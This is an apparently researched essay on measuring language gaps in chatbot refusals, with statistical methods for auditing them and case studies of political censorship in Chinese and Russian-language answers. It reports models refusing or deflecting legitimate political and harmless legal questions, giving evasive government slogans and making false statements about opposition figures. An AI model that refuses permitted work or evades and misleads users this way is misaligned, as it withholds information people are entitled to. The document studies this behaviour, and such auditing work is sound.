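Human coders are the usual standard for checking automatic methods, but they also disagree with each other. Two graduate students rated 100 answers for Samway and colleagues on a five-point scale, from strongly rejecting a restriction on rights to strongly endorsing it. They gave the same rating to 56 answers and were within one point on 95. In studies of several languages, a strict Russian coder and a lenient English one can also create an apparent gap between the results for the two languages. Bilingual coders who label answers in both languages can help detect this.

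All these methods can miss omissions, because an answer may look complete to anyone who doesn't know what is missing. Graders can catch these by checking each answer against a list of required facts. Pan and Xu required an answer about Gao Yu to mention that she is a journalist and was arrested. Their accuracy scores agreed with human judgments 83% of the time, less often than their refusal labels did. For the Minsk question, the checklist might contain the disputed election, the marches and the mass arrests.

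A checklist of facts can't detect the omission of a fact that isn't on it, and it doesn't measure slant. Choosing the facts is itself a political decision, so researchers should settle the list before reading any answers and draw on sources in more than one language. They should apply the checklist only to answers that respond to the question, because otherwise every refusal counts a second time as an omission.

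### How consistent judge models are across languages

Few research teams can hire coders in a dozen languages, so judge models are attractive, but researchers don't always check them in the languages they are used to judge. Doğruöz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge*, surveyed 33 papers that used judge models in multilingual settings or in languages with little training text. In eight of the papers, the researchers did not check the judge at all. In another, they used a judge for five languages but tested it against human ratings only in English.

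Judge models can be very accurate when the category is clear. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compared two current judge models with human labels on 185 answers to harmful requests in English or a mix of English, Chinese and Spanish. The judges matched the human labels on refusal for 182 and 183 answers, but on whether the answer gave usable harmful help for 178 and 177.

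An earlier study, *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Fu and Liu, 2025), seems much more discouraging, partly because of the statistic it used. It tested five judge models, since replaced, on tasks that together covered 25 languages. Each judge saw the same correct answers in several languages and had to say whether they were correct. Agreement between languages averaged about 0.3 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

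Kappa discounts the agreement expected by chance, so it can be low even when verdicts nearly always match. If a judge says "correct" almost every time, chance alone would produce a lot of agreement. On one set of questions, GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7% of the answers and had a kappa of only 0.14. Those figures imply that its verdicts in any two languages matched about 96% of the time. GPT-4o had a higher kappa, 0.54, on a set of summaries, although its verdicts there matched only about 79% of the time. The same can happen with refusals if they are rare, so an audit should report the plain percentage of agreement alongside kappa.

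Fu and Liu also found that judges were generally more consistent when they gave yes-or-no verdicts than when they gave grades from 1 to 5. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) had four judge models grade the same professionally translated answers in 23 languages. Average grades still differed by about 0.4 to 0.5 points across languages, with Hindi and Hebrew near the top and Italian, French and Spanish near the bottom. Languages with less text on the web tended to get higher grades. An audit that graded political answers this way could rate Hindi answers half a point higher than equivalent French ones.

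Zhou, Resck and colleagues found the same tendency in trained evaluators, which give each answer a numerical score. With a single pass mark for all languages, the share of answers that passed differed by up to 43 percentage points between languages. For example, one answer accepted the premise of the question "Why does free speech lead to hate speech?" An evaluator scored the answer −4.51 in English, which failed, and +3.57 in Ukrainian, which passed.

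Adjusting the scores separately for each language shrank these gaps by 60.9% on average. The adjustment requires knowing which language an answer is in, and software can misidentify text that mixes languages. Auditors know which language they asked in but can't assume the model replied in it. One model Vij and colleagues tested answered half of its Cantonese prompts entirely in English.

Language also affects judges that compare two answers. In *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, Yin (2026) found that four judges changed 10.7–14.4% of their preferences when the same pairs appeared in Chinese or in a mixture of Chinese and English. These judges did not systematically prefer English answers, but *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) reports that judges mostly favoured the English answer when the question was in English.

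### Translating answers before judging them

Translating every answer into one language lets the judge work in that language alone. Samway and colleagues translated all their answers into English before judging them. To check whether translation affected the scores, they had another model, Gemma 3, judge both the translations and the originals. The scores were close for most languages, but for Zulu, translation shifted them towards endorsing restrictions and towards the ends of the scale. Pan and Xu instead translated from English into Chinese, and people who reviewed 5% of the translations found no errors.

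Translating answers before classifying them can remove what researchers are looking for, since it may turn a polite evasion into a blunt refusal or replace a loaded term with a neutral one. According to *Command A* (2025), Cohere decided language by language whether to translate its Command A model's answers before judging them, depending on which worked better in trials. This may give the most accurate verdict in each language, but the errors could then differ between languages, so researchers need to measure each language's errors separately.

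### Correcting for unequal errors

Two numbers describe how well a classifier detects refusals. *Sensitivity* is the share of real refusals that it labels as refusals. *Specificity* is the share of other answers that it correctly labels as something else. Suppose a model refuses 30% of questions in both English and another language, and the classifier has a specificity of 0.99 in both. Its sensitivity is 0.97 in English but only 0.80 in the other language, perhaps because refusals there are less direct. With 1,000 answers in each language, the results would be:

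| | English | Other language |
|---|---|---|
| Real refusals | 300 | 300 |
| Real refusals that the classifier finds | 291 | 240 |
| Other answers that it wrongly labels as refusals | 7 | 7 |
| Total that it labels as refusals | 298 | 247 |
| Observed refusal rate | 29.8% | 24.7% |

The audit would show a gap of about 5 percentage points, even though the model refuses equally often in both languages. Asking more questions would only make the false gap look more certain.

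If researchers know the sensitivity and specificity, they can correct the rates. The observed rate is made up of the real refusals that the classifier finds and the other answers that it mislabels:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Rearranging this gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For English, this is (0.298 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.97 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.288 / 0.96 = 0.30. For the other language, it is 0.237 / 0.79, which is also 0.30, so the false gap disappears. Epidemiologists use the same formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to estimate how common a disease is from imperfect test results.

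The accuracy of the correction depends on how accurately sensitivity and specificity are estimated. Suppose coders find 50 refusals in the other language, and the classifier labelled 40 of them correctly. The estimated sensitivity is 0.80, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.67 to 0.89. Across that interval, the corrected refusal rate falls from about 36% to 27%, a wider range than the false gap the correction was supposed to remove.

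The coders should label a random sample of all the answers. If they check only the answers that the classifier labelled as refusals, they won't see the refusals it missed. At a refusal rate of 30%, finding 50 refusals takes about 170 answers in each language, and a lower rate requires more. The sample should also come from the models and topics in the audit, since a classifier that recognises refusals to help with crimes may be worse at recognising refusals to discuss an election.

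### What to report for each language

An overall accuracy figure can hide a language in which the classifier works badly. In the test that Vij and colleagues describe, the judge disagreed with human reviewers on 18.9% of labels in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu, but on no more than 5% in four of the ten languages. An audit should therefore report the following for each language separately:

- The full text of the prompts, who translated and reviewed them, and which terms the reviewers disputed.
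- How many answers people labelled by hand, how the researchers chose those answers, who the coders were and how often they agreed.
- The classifier's sensitivity and specificity for refusals, deflections and omissions, each with a confidence interval.
- The rates before and after correction.
- The share of answers without a usable label, including nonsense, replies in the wrong language and cases where the judge declined.
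- If the researchers translated the answers first, how often the verdict changes when the judge reads the original.

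## Separating a language effect from chance and from general caution

Even with well-matched prompts and accurate labels, a model may refuse more often in one language for reasons unrelated to politics. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so some of the difference may be due to chance. Statistical tests show how large a difference chance could produce. The model may also be more cautious in that language about everything, including medicines and door locks. To allow for this, researchers subtract the difference in refusal rates they find on non-political prompts.

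### The language gap and the adjusted language gap

With English as the control language, the language gap in refusals for another language, L, is

language gap = refusal rate in L − refusal rate in English

Both rates come from matched prompts, and the same formula works for deflections or omissions. The *adjusted language gap* subtracts the gap on the control set:

adjusted language gap = language gap on political prompts − language gap on control prompts

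Economists call this kind of calculation a difference-in-differences. Suppose researchers put 200 political prompts and 200 control prompts to a model, once in English and once in L, with these invented results:

| | Political prompts | Control prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Model refuses in both languages | 29 | 8 |
| Model refuses only in L | 31 | 16 |
| Model refuses only in English | 9 | 6 |
| Model answers in both languages | 131 | 170 |
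| Refusal rate in L | 30% | 12% |
| Refusal rate in English | 19% | 7% |
| Language gap | 11 points | 5 points |

The adjusted gap is 11 − 5 = 6 percentage points. Nearly half of the original gap also appears on prompts without any politics.

This subtraction assumes that general caution adds the same number of points to both kinds of prompt, which is plausible only if both are about equally likely to trigger caution. Recipes can show that a model works normally in L, but they are poor controls for caution because a model will explain how to bake bread in almost any language. The control gap would be close to zero even if the model were much more cautious in L. Harmless questions about drug doses or how locks work are better controls, because a cautious model sometimes refuses them.

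Prompts that a model nearly always refuses are poor controls too. Liu and colleagues used the same calculation to compare developers instead of languages, matching 58 political requests with 58 other harmful requests of similar severity. Four Chinese models refused 88.8% of the political requests and four American models refused 64.7%, a gap of 24.1 points. On the other requests, the rates were 100% and 94.3%, a gap of 5.7 points, which leaves an adjusted gap of 18.4 points. But the Chinese models had reached the maximum refusal rate on the control requests, so the control gap may understate how much more cautious they are in general.

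### Testing the gap with matched pairs

In the worked example, the model treats 160 of the 200 political prompts the same way in both languages. McNemar's test looks at the other 40. If language made no difference, chance would split them about evenly, with roughly 20 refusals in each language. The actual split is 31 to 9, which gives a test statistic of

(31 − 9)² / (31 + 9) = 484 / 40 = 12.1

A split at least this uneven would happen by chance about five times in 10,000. This probability, about 0.0005, is the p-value, and researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. An exact version of the test, which treats each of the 40 prompts as a coin toss, gives 0.0007.

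For the control prompts the statistic is (16 − 6)² / 22 = 4.5, with a p-value of about 0.03, or 0.05 in the exact version. The adjusted gap needs its own test, because a highly significant political gap and a barely significant control gap don't by themselves show that politics matters. Two results can fall on different sides of a significance threshold without differing much from each other.

The first step is to find the standard error of each gap, which measures how much the gap would typically vary from one sample of prompts to another. If the model refuses *b* prompts only in L and *c* only in English, out of *n* prompts, then

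standard error = √[((b + c) / n − gap²) / n]

This gives standard errors of 3.1 points for the political gap and 2.3 for the control gap. Because the two sets contain different prompts, the standard error of the adjusted gap is √(3.1² + 2.3²), or about 3.8 points. Its 95% confidence interval is 6 ± 1.96 × 3.8, or about −1.5 to 13.5, which includes zero. The researchers have good evidence that the model refuses political prompts more often in L, but they can't rule out that general caution explains the whole increase.

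Pairing the answers makes the test more precise. If the researchers treated the two political refusal rates as coming from separate sets of prompts, the standard error would be 4.3 points instead of 3.1. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends paired comparisons because some questions are harder than others for any model, and pairing removes that shared variation. Pairing also removes the variation that arises because some prompts tend to provoke refusals in every language.

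Even with pairing, the example has too few prompts. The researchers would need about 650 in each set to have an 80% chance of detecting a true adjusted gap of 6 points.

### Why each prompt needs several answers

McNemar's test allows for chance across a whole set of prompts, but one answer in each language reveals little about any single prompt. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) put 876 harmful requests to four small, older models, five times at each of four temperatures. Temperature controls how random the choice of words is. Each answer was classified as a refusal, partial help or full help. At a temperature of 1, the classification changed at least once in five attempts for 12.6% to 23.6% of the requests, depending on the model. Answers to ambiguous requests varied most, especially when the request was for copyrighted text. Many political requests are also ambiguous, so answers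 to them may vary too, though Larsen did not test them separately.

In an audit of language gaps, it is better to record the share of refusals for each prompt in each language than only the most common response. For a different purpose, Larsen recommends taking enough samples to find a model's most common response to each request, but this would hide some gaps. A model that refuses a prompt 60% of the time in Russian and 90% in English would be counted as refusing in both languages.

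Repeated answers also let researchers check directly for chance. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT's website with its API by sending 401 multiple-choice questions through each three times, with and without web search. On one safety test without search, two API answers to the same question disagreed 4.3% of the time, and two website answers disagreed 8.2% of the time. An API answer and a website answer disagreed more often, 10.3% of the time.

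The same comparison works for languages. Suppose a model refuses a prompt with probability *p* in L and *q* in English. Then

disagreement between the languages − average disagreement within them = (p − q)²

If the model refuses 30% of the time in both languages, two English answers disagree 42% of the time, and so do one English answer and one answer in L, so the difference is zero, as it should be. Because this measure is squared, it can also detect language effects that the language gap doesn't show. For example, a model might refuse half the prompts more often in L and the other half more often in English. The language gap could then be zero even though language affects every prompt.

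Before comparing languages, researchers should test their analysis on two batches of English answers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a "null test" of this kind, which compares two samples from the same model. If the analysis finds a gap between the English batches more often than expected by chance, the analysis is flawed.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to zero to remove the randomness, unless the researchers want to study the model at that temperature. Doing so can exaggerate or hide a gap between languages. Suppose the first word of the answer decides whether the model refuses, and at the normal temperature it refuses a prompt 40% of the time in English and 60% of the time in L. At zero it always picks the most likely first word, so it never refuses in English and always refuses in L, and the gap grows from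 20 points to 100. If the rates were 10% and 40%, the model would never refuse in either language at zero, and the gap would disappear.

Setting the temperature to zero doesn't remove all the variation. Larsen found that between 4.9% and 12.0% of requests still changed category. Some of these changes came from the judge model, which occasionally gave different labels to identical answers.

### Why repeats are not independent evidence

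Ten answers to one prompt tell researchers less than single answers to ten different prompts. The *design effect* measures how much less. For *m* answers to each prompt, it is

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

where *r* is the correlation between answers to the same prompt. If *r* is 0, every answer is independent. If *r* is 1, the model always treats a given prompt the same way and repeats add nothing. With 200 prompts, ten answers to each and a correlation of 0.8, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.8 = 8.2. The 2,000 answers are worth 2,000 / 8.2, or about 244 independent ones. Even an unlimited number of repeats would be worth no more than 200 / 0.8 = 250, so new prompts would help far more.

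Treating repeated answers to the same prompt as independent can make weak evidence look strong. Suppose the researchers in the worked example ask every political question ten times and the model behaves identically each time. If they count every repeat as a new pair, the split becomes 310 to 90 and McNemar's statistic rises from 12.1 to 121, although they have learned nothing new about other prompts. They can avoid this by first calculating each prompt's refusal rate in each language, then analysing the 200 differences.

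Repeats are more useful when the model is less consistent. In Miller's example, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correlation between repeated answers to the same question is a third. Asking twice then cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and asking four times cuts it by half. Repeats can also help more when measuring the gap between languages than when measuring a single refusal rate, because comparing the languages prompt by prompt already removes much of the variation between prompts. According to *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), combining paired comparisons with averaging over repeats makes it possible to detect differences several times smaller.

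Translations of the same question are not independent. Miller analysed a test with 250 maths problems, each in ten languages. Treating the 2,500 versions as separate questions gave a standard error of 0.86 points, but grouping the translations of each problem raised it to 1.62. An audit that averages refusal rates over many languages needs the same correction. Researchers should also group prompts that concern the same event.

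### Mixed-effects models

An audit with many prompts, languages and repeats is easier to analyse with a single statistical model. A *mixed-effects model* estimates the effects of interest, such as language, while allowing prompts to differ from one another. For refusals, a common form is

log-odds of refusal = a + b × L + c × political + d × (L × political) + prompt effect

The odds of refusal are the probability of refusing divided by the probability of not refusing. *L* is 1 for answers in that language and 0 for English, and *political* is 1 for political prompts and 0 for controls. *b* is the effect of the language on control prompts, and *d* is the extra effect on political ones. The prompt effect is each prompt's general tendency to provoke refusals.

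Encarnación and colleagues used a prompt effect of this kind to account for repeated answers. In language audits, it is usually better to also let the language effect vary between prompts, because otherwise adding repeats can make the estimated effect look more certain than it is.

Because *d* measures a change in odds, it can give a different impression from the adjusted gap in percentage points. In the worked example, the model refuses 31 political prompts only in L and 9 only in the other language. For controls, the counts are 16 and 6. The ratios are 3.4 and 2.7, so the language effect is about 1.3 times as large for political prompts, with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 4.3. On this scale there is hardly any sign that politics matters. The two scales differ because the model refuses political prompts more often, so the same change in odds moves their refusal rate by more percentage points.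 Researchers should choose their main scale before seeing the results and report both.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) recommends mixed models partly because they separate variation between questions from inconsistency in responses to the same question. A 30% refusal rate could mean that a model always refuses three prompts in ten, or that it refuses every prompt 30% of the time. Asking again would help users only in the second case.

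The uncertainty also depends on how widely the researchers want to generalise. *New Report*, an announcement from the American standards agency NIST, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider range of questions they represent. The second estimate is less certain because a different selection of questions could have given a different result.

A result can also depend on which models were tested. When Liu and colleagues asked four Chinese models for help with lawful activities, the models were more likely to refuse if the activity involved organising other people. This effect was 18.8 points larger for political activities than for non-political ones. The p-value was 0.037 when the analysis allowed for the choice of topics, but 0.26 when it allowed for the choice of models. The data support a claim about these four models across similar topics,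 but four models are too few to support a claim about Chinese models in general.

### Correcting for many comparisons

Suppose the 11-point gap comes from an audit that compares English with 12 other languages in ten models. That makes 120 comparisons, of which about six would be significant at the 5% level even if language had no effect. Reporting only those would make chance differences look like a language effect.

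The Holm–Bonferroni method limits the chance of making even one false claim. With 120 tests, it compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 / 120, or about 0.0004, the next smallest with 0.05 / 119, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The worked example's p-value of 0.0005 would narrowly fail if it were the smallest.

The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more lenient. It is designed to keep false claims to about 5% of the claims researchers make. The threshold for the *k*th smallest p-value is k × 0.05 / 120, so if the example's p-value came tenth, its threshold would be about 0.004 and it would pass easily. This method suits a broad search for languages that deserve a closer look, while Holm–Bonferroni is safer for accusing a specific company of treating a specific language differently. With either method, the correction should cover every comparison the researchers made,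 including those they leave out of the final report.

### Showing that two languages get similar treatment

To claim that a model treats two languages alike, researchers need an *equivalence test*. A nonsignificant result isn't enough, since a small audit could easily miss a large gap. Before collecting data, researchers choose the largest gap they would consider unimportant, such as 10 points in either direction. The data rule out a larger gap if the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely within that margin.

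In the worked example, the 90% interval for the adjusted gap runs from about −0.3 to 12.3 points. It includes zero but extends past the 10-point margin, so the researchers can conclude neither that politics widens the gap nor that it makes no important difference. Stricter margins require much larger audits. With a margin of 5 points and no true adjusted gap, the researchers would need roughly 1,000 prompts in each set for an 80% chance of showing equivalence.

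Liu and colleagues used an equivalence test with a 10-point margin to check whether Chinese models treated political activity in foreign countries and in fictional places alike. The refusal rates were 24.0% and 28.5%, and the difference passed the test with a p-value of 0.004. They call the two conditions "statistically indistinguishable", but the 4.5-point difference is significant in their own regression. Both results can be correct, because a difference can be real and still smaller than the margin. Whether a difference of 4.5 points matters is a judgement that readers have to make separately from the test.

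### Uneven refusals in a legal setting

Refusals can vary widely between languages even when the subject isn't politics. Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, tested four small models that lawyers could run on their own computers to protect confidential material. They used 1,000 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, 200 in each of five categories, such as violence and illegal activity. They also asked the models to extract key information from 1,652 paragraphs of Swiss criminal judgments. They ran both tests in English, French and German, with and without an opening statement that the user was legal counsel at a national supreme court.

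The table gives the refusal rates for two of the models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and the Swiss model Apertus. The first figure in each cell is the rate without the opening statement and the second is the rate with it.

| Model and material | English | French | German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, harmless prompts | 7.3% → 13.2% | 16.8% → 46.9% | 16.5% → 53.3% |
| Llama, court paragraphs | 18.8% → 69.0% | 12.5% → 23.4% | 25.6% → 28.5% |
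| Apertus, harmless prompts | 5.6% → 12.2% | 1.4% → 25.1% | 1.9% → 3.5% |
| Apertus, court paragraphs | 1.4% → 3.9% | 1.1% → 19.3% | 0.8% → 2.5% |

Even without the opening statement, Llama refused the harmless prompts 9.5 points more often in French than in English. Someone who had asked it only political questions might have mistaken a gap of that size for political censorship. Google's Gemma 4 did the opposite, refusing 10.7% of the harmless prompts in English, 6.3% in French and 4.0% in German. Alibaba's Qwen 3 refused almost none in any of the three languages.

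The direction of the gap can also depend on the task. With the opening statement, Llama refused the harmless prompts about four times as often in German as in English, but it refused the court paragraphs more than twice as often in English as in German. A single correction for Llama's general caution in German would therefore not work for both tasks. Control prompts need to resemble the political prompts in format and task as well as in apparent risk. For example, if the political prompts ask for speeches, the controls should too.

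Kucherenko and colleagues used exact McNemar tests with the Holm–Bonferroni correction to compare answers with and without the opening statement. For both Llama and Apertus, the statement significantly increased refusals in every language and on both kinds of material. These tests don't show whether the effect differed between languages. But for Apertus on the harmless prompts, the statement raised the refusal rate by 23.7 percentage points in French and 1.6 in German, a difference far too large for chance to explain with 1,000 prompts in each language.

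The researchers also read Apertus's German answers and confirmed that it was complying, so missed refusals don't explain its low refusal rate in German. But they translated the prompts with DeepL, so some of the differences may come from the wording of the translations. They ran the models at a temperature of zero, and the gaps may be larger or smaller at ordinary settings.

### What an audit must record

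NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI bodies, recommends keeping full logs and settings. The guidance mainly covers tests of what models can do and excludes tests of refusals, but audits of language gaps need the same records:

- The exact model version and the company running it, because different providers can run the same model in ways that change its answers.
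- The date and time of every request.
- The access route, such as the website, app or API, along with the location, the type of account and whether web search was on.
- The full system prompt (the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's question) and its language, or a note that the company keeps it hidden.
- The temperature and any other settings that affect the answers.
- The number of repeats for each prompt in each language, including failed attempts.
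- Every raw answer, including error messages, with the label it received and the judge model's full output.

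## Audits that ask about one country's politics in several languages

Many of the best-known audits test how chatbots respond to questions about one country's politics, usually Russia's or China's, in that country's language and in English. Focusing on one country lets researchers pick questions they know are sensitive there, but it doesn't show whether a difference between the languages would also appear in questions about other countries' politics.

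### Russian politics in early chatbots

In *The silence of the LLMs*, Urman and Makhortykh (2025) asked OpenAI's ChatGPT, Microsoft's Bing Chat and Google's Bard about politics in Russian, Ukrainian and English. The questions covered Vladimir Putin's government, the Russian opposition, and politicians in Ukraine and the United States. Comparing the responses shows whether a chatbot avoids questions about all these politicians or only about Putin.

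Bard consistently refused to answer questions about Putin in Russian, even when Google's own search engine could find the information, so a lack of information can't explain the refusals. The refusals also broadly matched censorship guidelines that, according to data leaked from the Russian company Yandex, came from the Russian authorities. This doesn't show that Google was following the guidelines, because a company that wanted to keep its chatbot out of Russian controversies would probably avoid many of the same subjects, with much the same effect on people asking in Russian.

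The chatbots also made false statements more often in Russian and Ukrainian than in English. Bard was more likely than the others to make them about opponents of the Russian government, such as Alexei Navalny and Volodymyr Zelensky. Russian propaganda in the training text might explain some of the errors in Russian, but is a less convincing explanation for those in Ukrainian. The models may have had less Ukrainian text to learn from.

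NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested chatbots on false news claims. The chatbots failed 55% of the time in Russian, 43% in English and 34% in French. English has far more text online than French, so the amount of text in a language doesn't fully explain the differences either.

Google replaced Bard with Gemini in early 2024, and OpenAI has replaced all three ChatGPT models in the study (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o), so these results are now historical. In a follow-up test, Urman and Makhortykh found that Gemini restricted political information beyond what Google had officially confirmed. GPT-4 and GPT-4o made fewer false statements, but still made more in Russian and Ukrainian than in English.

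Western chatbots did better in a more recent audit. In *The AI lens of cognitive warfare*, Samokhodskyi (2026) describes asking ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok seven questions about the war in Ukraine in the same three languages. They answered 86–95% correctly. The audit focused on Russian claims about the war, so it doesn't directly retest Bard's refusal to answer questions about Putin.

### Chinese politics in nine models

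Pan and Xu compared four Chinese models with five American ones. Seven date from 2023: BaiChuan, ChatGLM, Baidu's Ernie Bot, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Meta's Llama 2 and an "uncensored" version of Llama 2. They tested the other two, DeepSeek and GPT-4o, in 2025, and newer models have since overtaken all nine.

The 145 questions include subjects that Chinese censors suppress completely, such as protests and dissidents, and subjects on which they suppress only some views, such as Taiwan. Each model was asked all the questions in each of up to 100 conversations, in a different random order each time. If the models could see the earlier questions, one refusal may have made the next more likely, so the refusal rate might be different for people who ask only a single question.

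In Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time. The Chinese models also generally gave shorter answers, even after Pan and Xu excluded the refusals.

The two groups differed less clearly on the third outcome, complete inaccuracy. The rate was about 22% for DeepSeek but 8% for BaiChuan and ChatGLM, which is within the American models' range of 6–10%. But a model that often refuses gives fewer answers that could be inaccurate. If the 8% is a share of all BaiChuan's replies, including refusals, about one in five of the answers it gave was completely inaccurate.

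Some of these answers disputed the question's premise. When Pan and Xu asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, one model replied that no official information in China indicated that he was a democracy activist. Others left out the substance. An answer about internet censorship said that the government manages the internet "in accordance with the law" but didn't mention the Great Firewall, which blocks foreign websites. The category therefore mixes falsehoods with omissions and deflections.

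Pan and Xu tested whether Chinese models refuse more often because they are less capable or more cautious in general. They looked separately at 30 less sensitive questions, on subjects such as regulations and historical events that people can look up on Baidu. The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on these questions, so neither explanation can account for the whole gap. Some refusals still extended to harmless subjects. DeepSeek, for example, refused to give travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong.

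Pan and Xu sent their questions through the APIs, so they may have missed other restrictions. When they tried Ernie Bot by hand, it responded to some prompts by suggesting a change of topic and then erasing the whole conversation from the chat history.

### What Chinese developers have to do

China's 2023 Interim Measures make companies responsible for keeping forbidden content out of their models' answers. According to Pan and Xu, developers must use lawful training data, register their algorithms, screen for illegal content and retrain models to prevent it. Article 21 sets penalties for violations under existing laws, including the Cybersecurity Law. China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, also audits how models answer politically sensitive questions. After a campaign from April to July 2025, it reported that BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that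 other companies had improved the software that blocks political and pornographic content.

*Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment*, by CEIAS, a research institute in Slovakia, describes requirements that developers maintain a library of at least 10,000 keywords and that their models refuse no more than 5% of the harmless questions in a required test. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had completed the registration required before a public launch.

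The ceiling on refusals means a developer can get into trouble if its model refuses too often, as well as if it says too much. An officially approved stock answer avoids both problems, which may be one reason some Chinese models now deflect questions they might once have refused, although the rules alone don't prove this.

The Measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, where most people write to chatbots in Chinese. Developers therefore have the strongest reason to restrict answers in Chinese, even though the Measures don't treat languages differently.

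### Does the developer matter more than the language?

Pan and Xu used the English version of their questions to test whether training text could also explain the refusals. Decades of censorship have removed much political information from the Chinese web, so a model could become evasive in Chinese just by learning from what remains. Such a model should refuse less in English. The models they tested did refuse less in English, but refusal rates differed much more between developers than between languages, so Pan and Xu conclude that training text can't fully explain why Chinese models refuse so much.

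Some simple algebra shows what this comparison depends on. For a Chinese model and an American one,

gap between developers = Chinese model's rate in Chinese − American model's rate in Chinese

gap between languages = Chinese model's rate in Chinese − Chinese model's rate in English

Subtracting the gap between languages from the gap between developers leaves

Chinese model's rate in English − American model's rate in Chinese

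The developer gap is therefore larger whenever the Chinese model refuses more often in English than the American model does in Chinese. The American models refused at most 2.8% of the time in Chinese, so any Chinese model that refuses more than 2.8% of the time in English meets this condition.

This makes the ranking fairly robust. Pan and Xu's list of refusal phrases probably missed deflections, but any missed in a Chinese model's Chinese answers would make both gaps too small by the same amount. Errors in classifying the English answers matter more, because translating those answers into Chinese could have turned vague wording into a standard apology and raised the English refusal rate. The translations passed review, so this is unlikely to have reversed the ranking for a model that refuses often. ChatGLM has the smallest margin for error, since it refused only 10% of the time even in Chinese.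 The comparison excludes Ernie Bot because Pan and Xu didn't test it in English.

The conclusion about causes is less secure. Comparing a model's Chinese and English answers doesn't isolate the effect of Chinese training text, because models carry what they learn in one language over to others. A model that learned mostly from censored Chinese text might also avoid discussing Tiananmen in English. Refusals in English show that the behavior isn't limited to Chinese, but it could still come from the training text, post-training or a filter.

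Newer models haven't become more open in English. Liu and colleagues asked four current Chinese models, including Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6, for help with lawful political activities in China. In English, the models refused 86% of the requests. Four American models refused 23%, far more than in Pan and Xu's study, perhaps because helping to organise a petition is riskier for a developer than providing facts. Liu and colleagues tested only the Chinese models in Chinese, so their data can't show whether developer or language matters more for such requests.

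The models did withhold help differently in the Chinese version. Deflections, such as sending the user to official channels without refusing outright, made up 23% of the political answers in Chinese and only 2% in English. Two AI reviewers labelled the Chinese answers, and the researchers had not yet resolved the reviewers' disagreements, so the exact figure may change, but a gap this large is unlikely to disappear.

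For slant, the ranking of causes can be reversed. Amayuelas and colleagues found that language explained more of the variation than the choice of model did, and that the models resembled each other. On average, a model's pattern across languages and topics correlated at 0.61 with the average pattern of the other ten. Shared training text would explain this similarity better than any one company's policy.

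### Requests to criticise China's government

Pan and Xu mostly asked for information, whereas SpeechMap, a volunteer project, tests whether models will help people write controversial material. In March 2025 its developer, who uses the name xlr8harder, gave several models 50 requests in English and Chinese, such as writing an essay about censorship under the Great Firewall. TechCrunch's *AI's answers on China differ depending on the language, analysis finds* (2025) describes the results.

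Qwen 2.5 72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, complied with most requests in English but only about half in Chinese. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was also less likely to comply in Chinese, as was R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 that the American company Perplexity had modified to remove its censorship. These models are now old, but the results for Claude and R1 1776 still show that a language gap on Chinese politics can arise without a Chinese company intending it.

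The developer called this a "generalization failure". On this account, a model learns in post-training to answer sensitive questions, mostly from English examples, and the lesson carries over poorly to Chinese. Censorship makes the problem worse because there is less critical Chinese text to learn from. The researchers whom TechCrunch consulted found this plausible but stressed different causes:

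- Vagrant Gautam, a computational linguist, pointed to the training text. A model that has seen little criticism of the Chinese government in Chinese is less likely to produce any.
- Chris Russell, who studies AI policy, pointed to safeguards. The methods for creating them don't work equally well in every language, and companies could use the difference to enforce separate rules.
- Geoffrey Rockwell, a professor of digital humanities, raised the question of translation. Chinese speakers may criticise their government in indirect ways that a machine translation of an English request doesn't capture.
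- Maarten Sap, a research scientist, noted that a model can learn a language without learning the social norms of the people who speak it.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet translated the requests, and xlr8harder had no way to check the translations, so Rockwell's concern is valid. It would be easy to test some of the other explanations by asking for essays in Chinese that criticise the American or French government. If models wrote these readily, neither weak Chinese nor general caution in Chinese could explain the gap. It would still be hard to separate the effect of training text from that of a deliberate rule. UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say* describes later research that tested the effect of training text directly.

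SpeechMap later asked several Chinese models 50 questions about China in English, Chinese and Finnish, and used an AI model to classify each answer as complete, evasive or a denial. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) compares the results for successive DeepSeek models. In Chinese, V3, released in December 2024, gave complete answers to 52% of the questions. The first version of R1, from January 2025, gave complete answers to 30%, and the May version to 2%. Nearly all the rest were evasions, often government slogans. In English, the May version was slightly more open than the January version.

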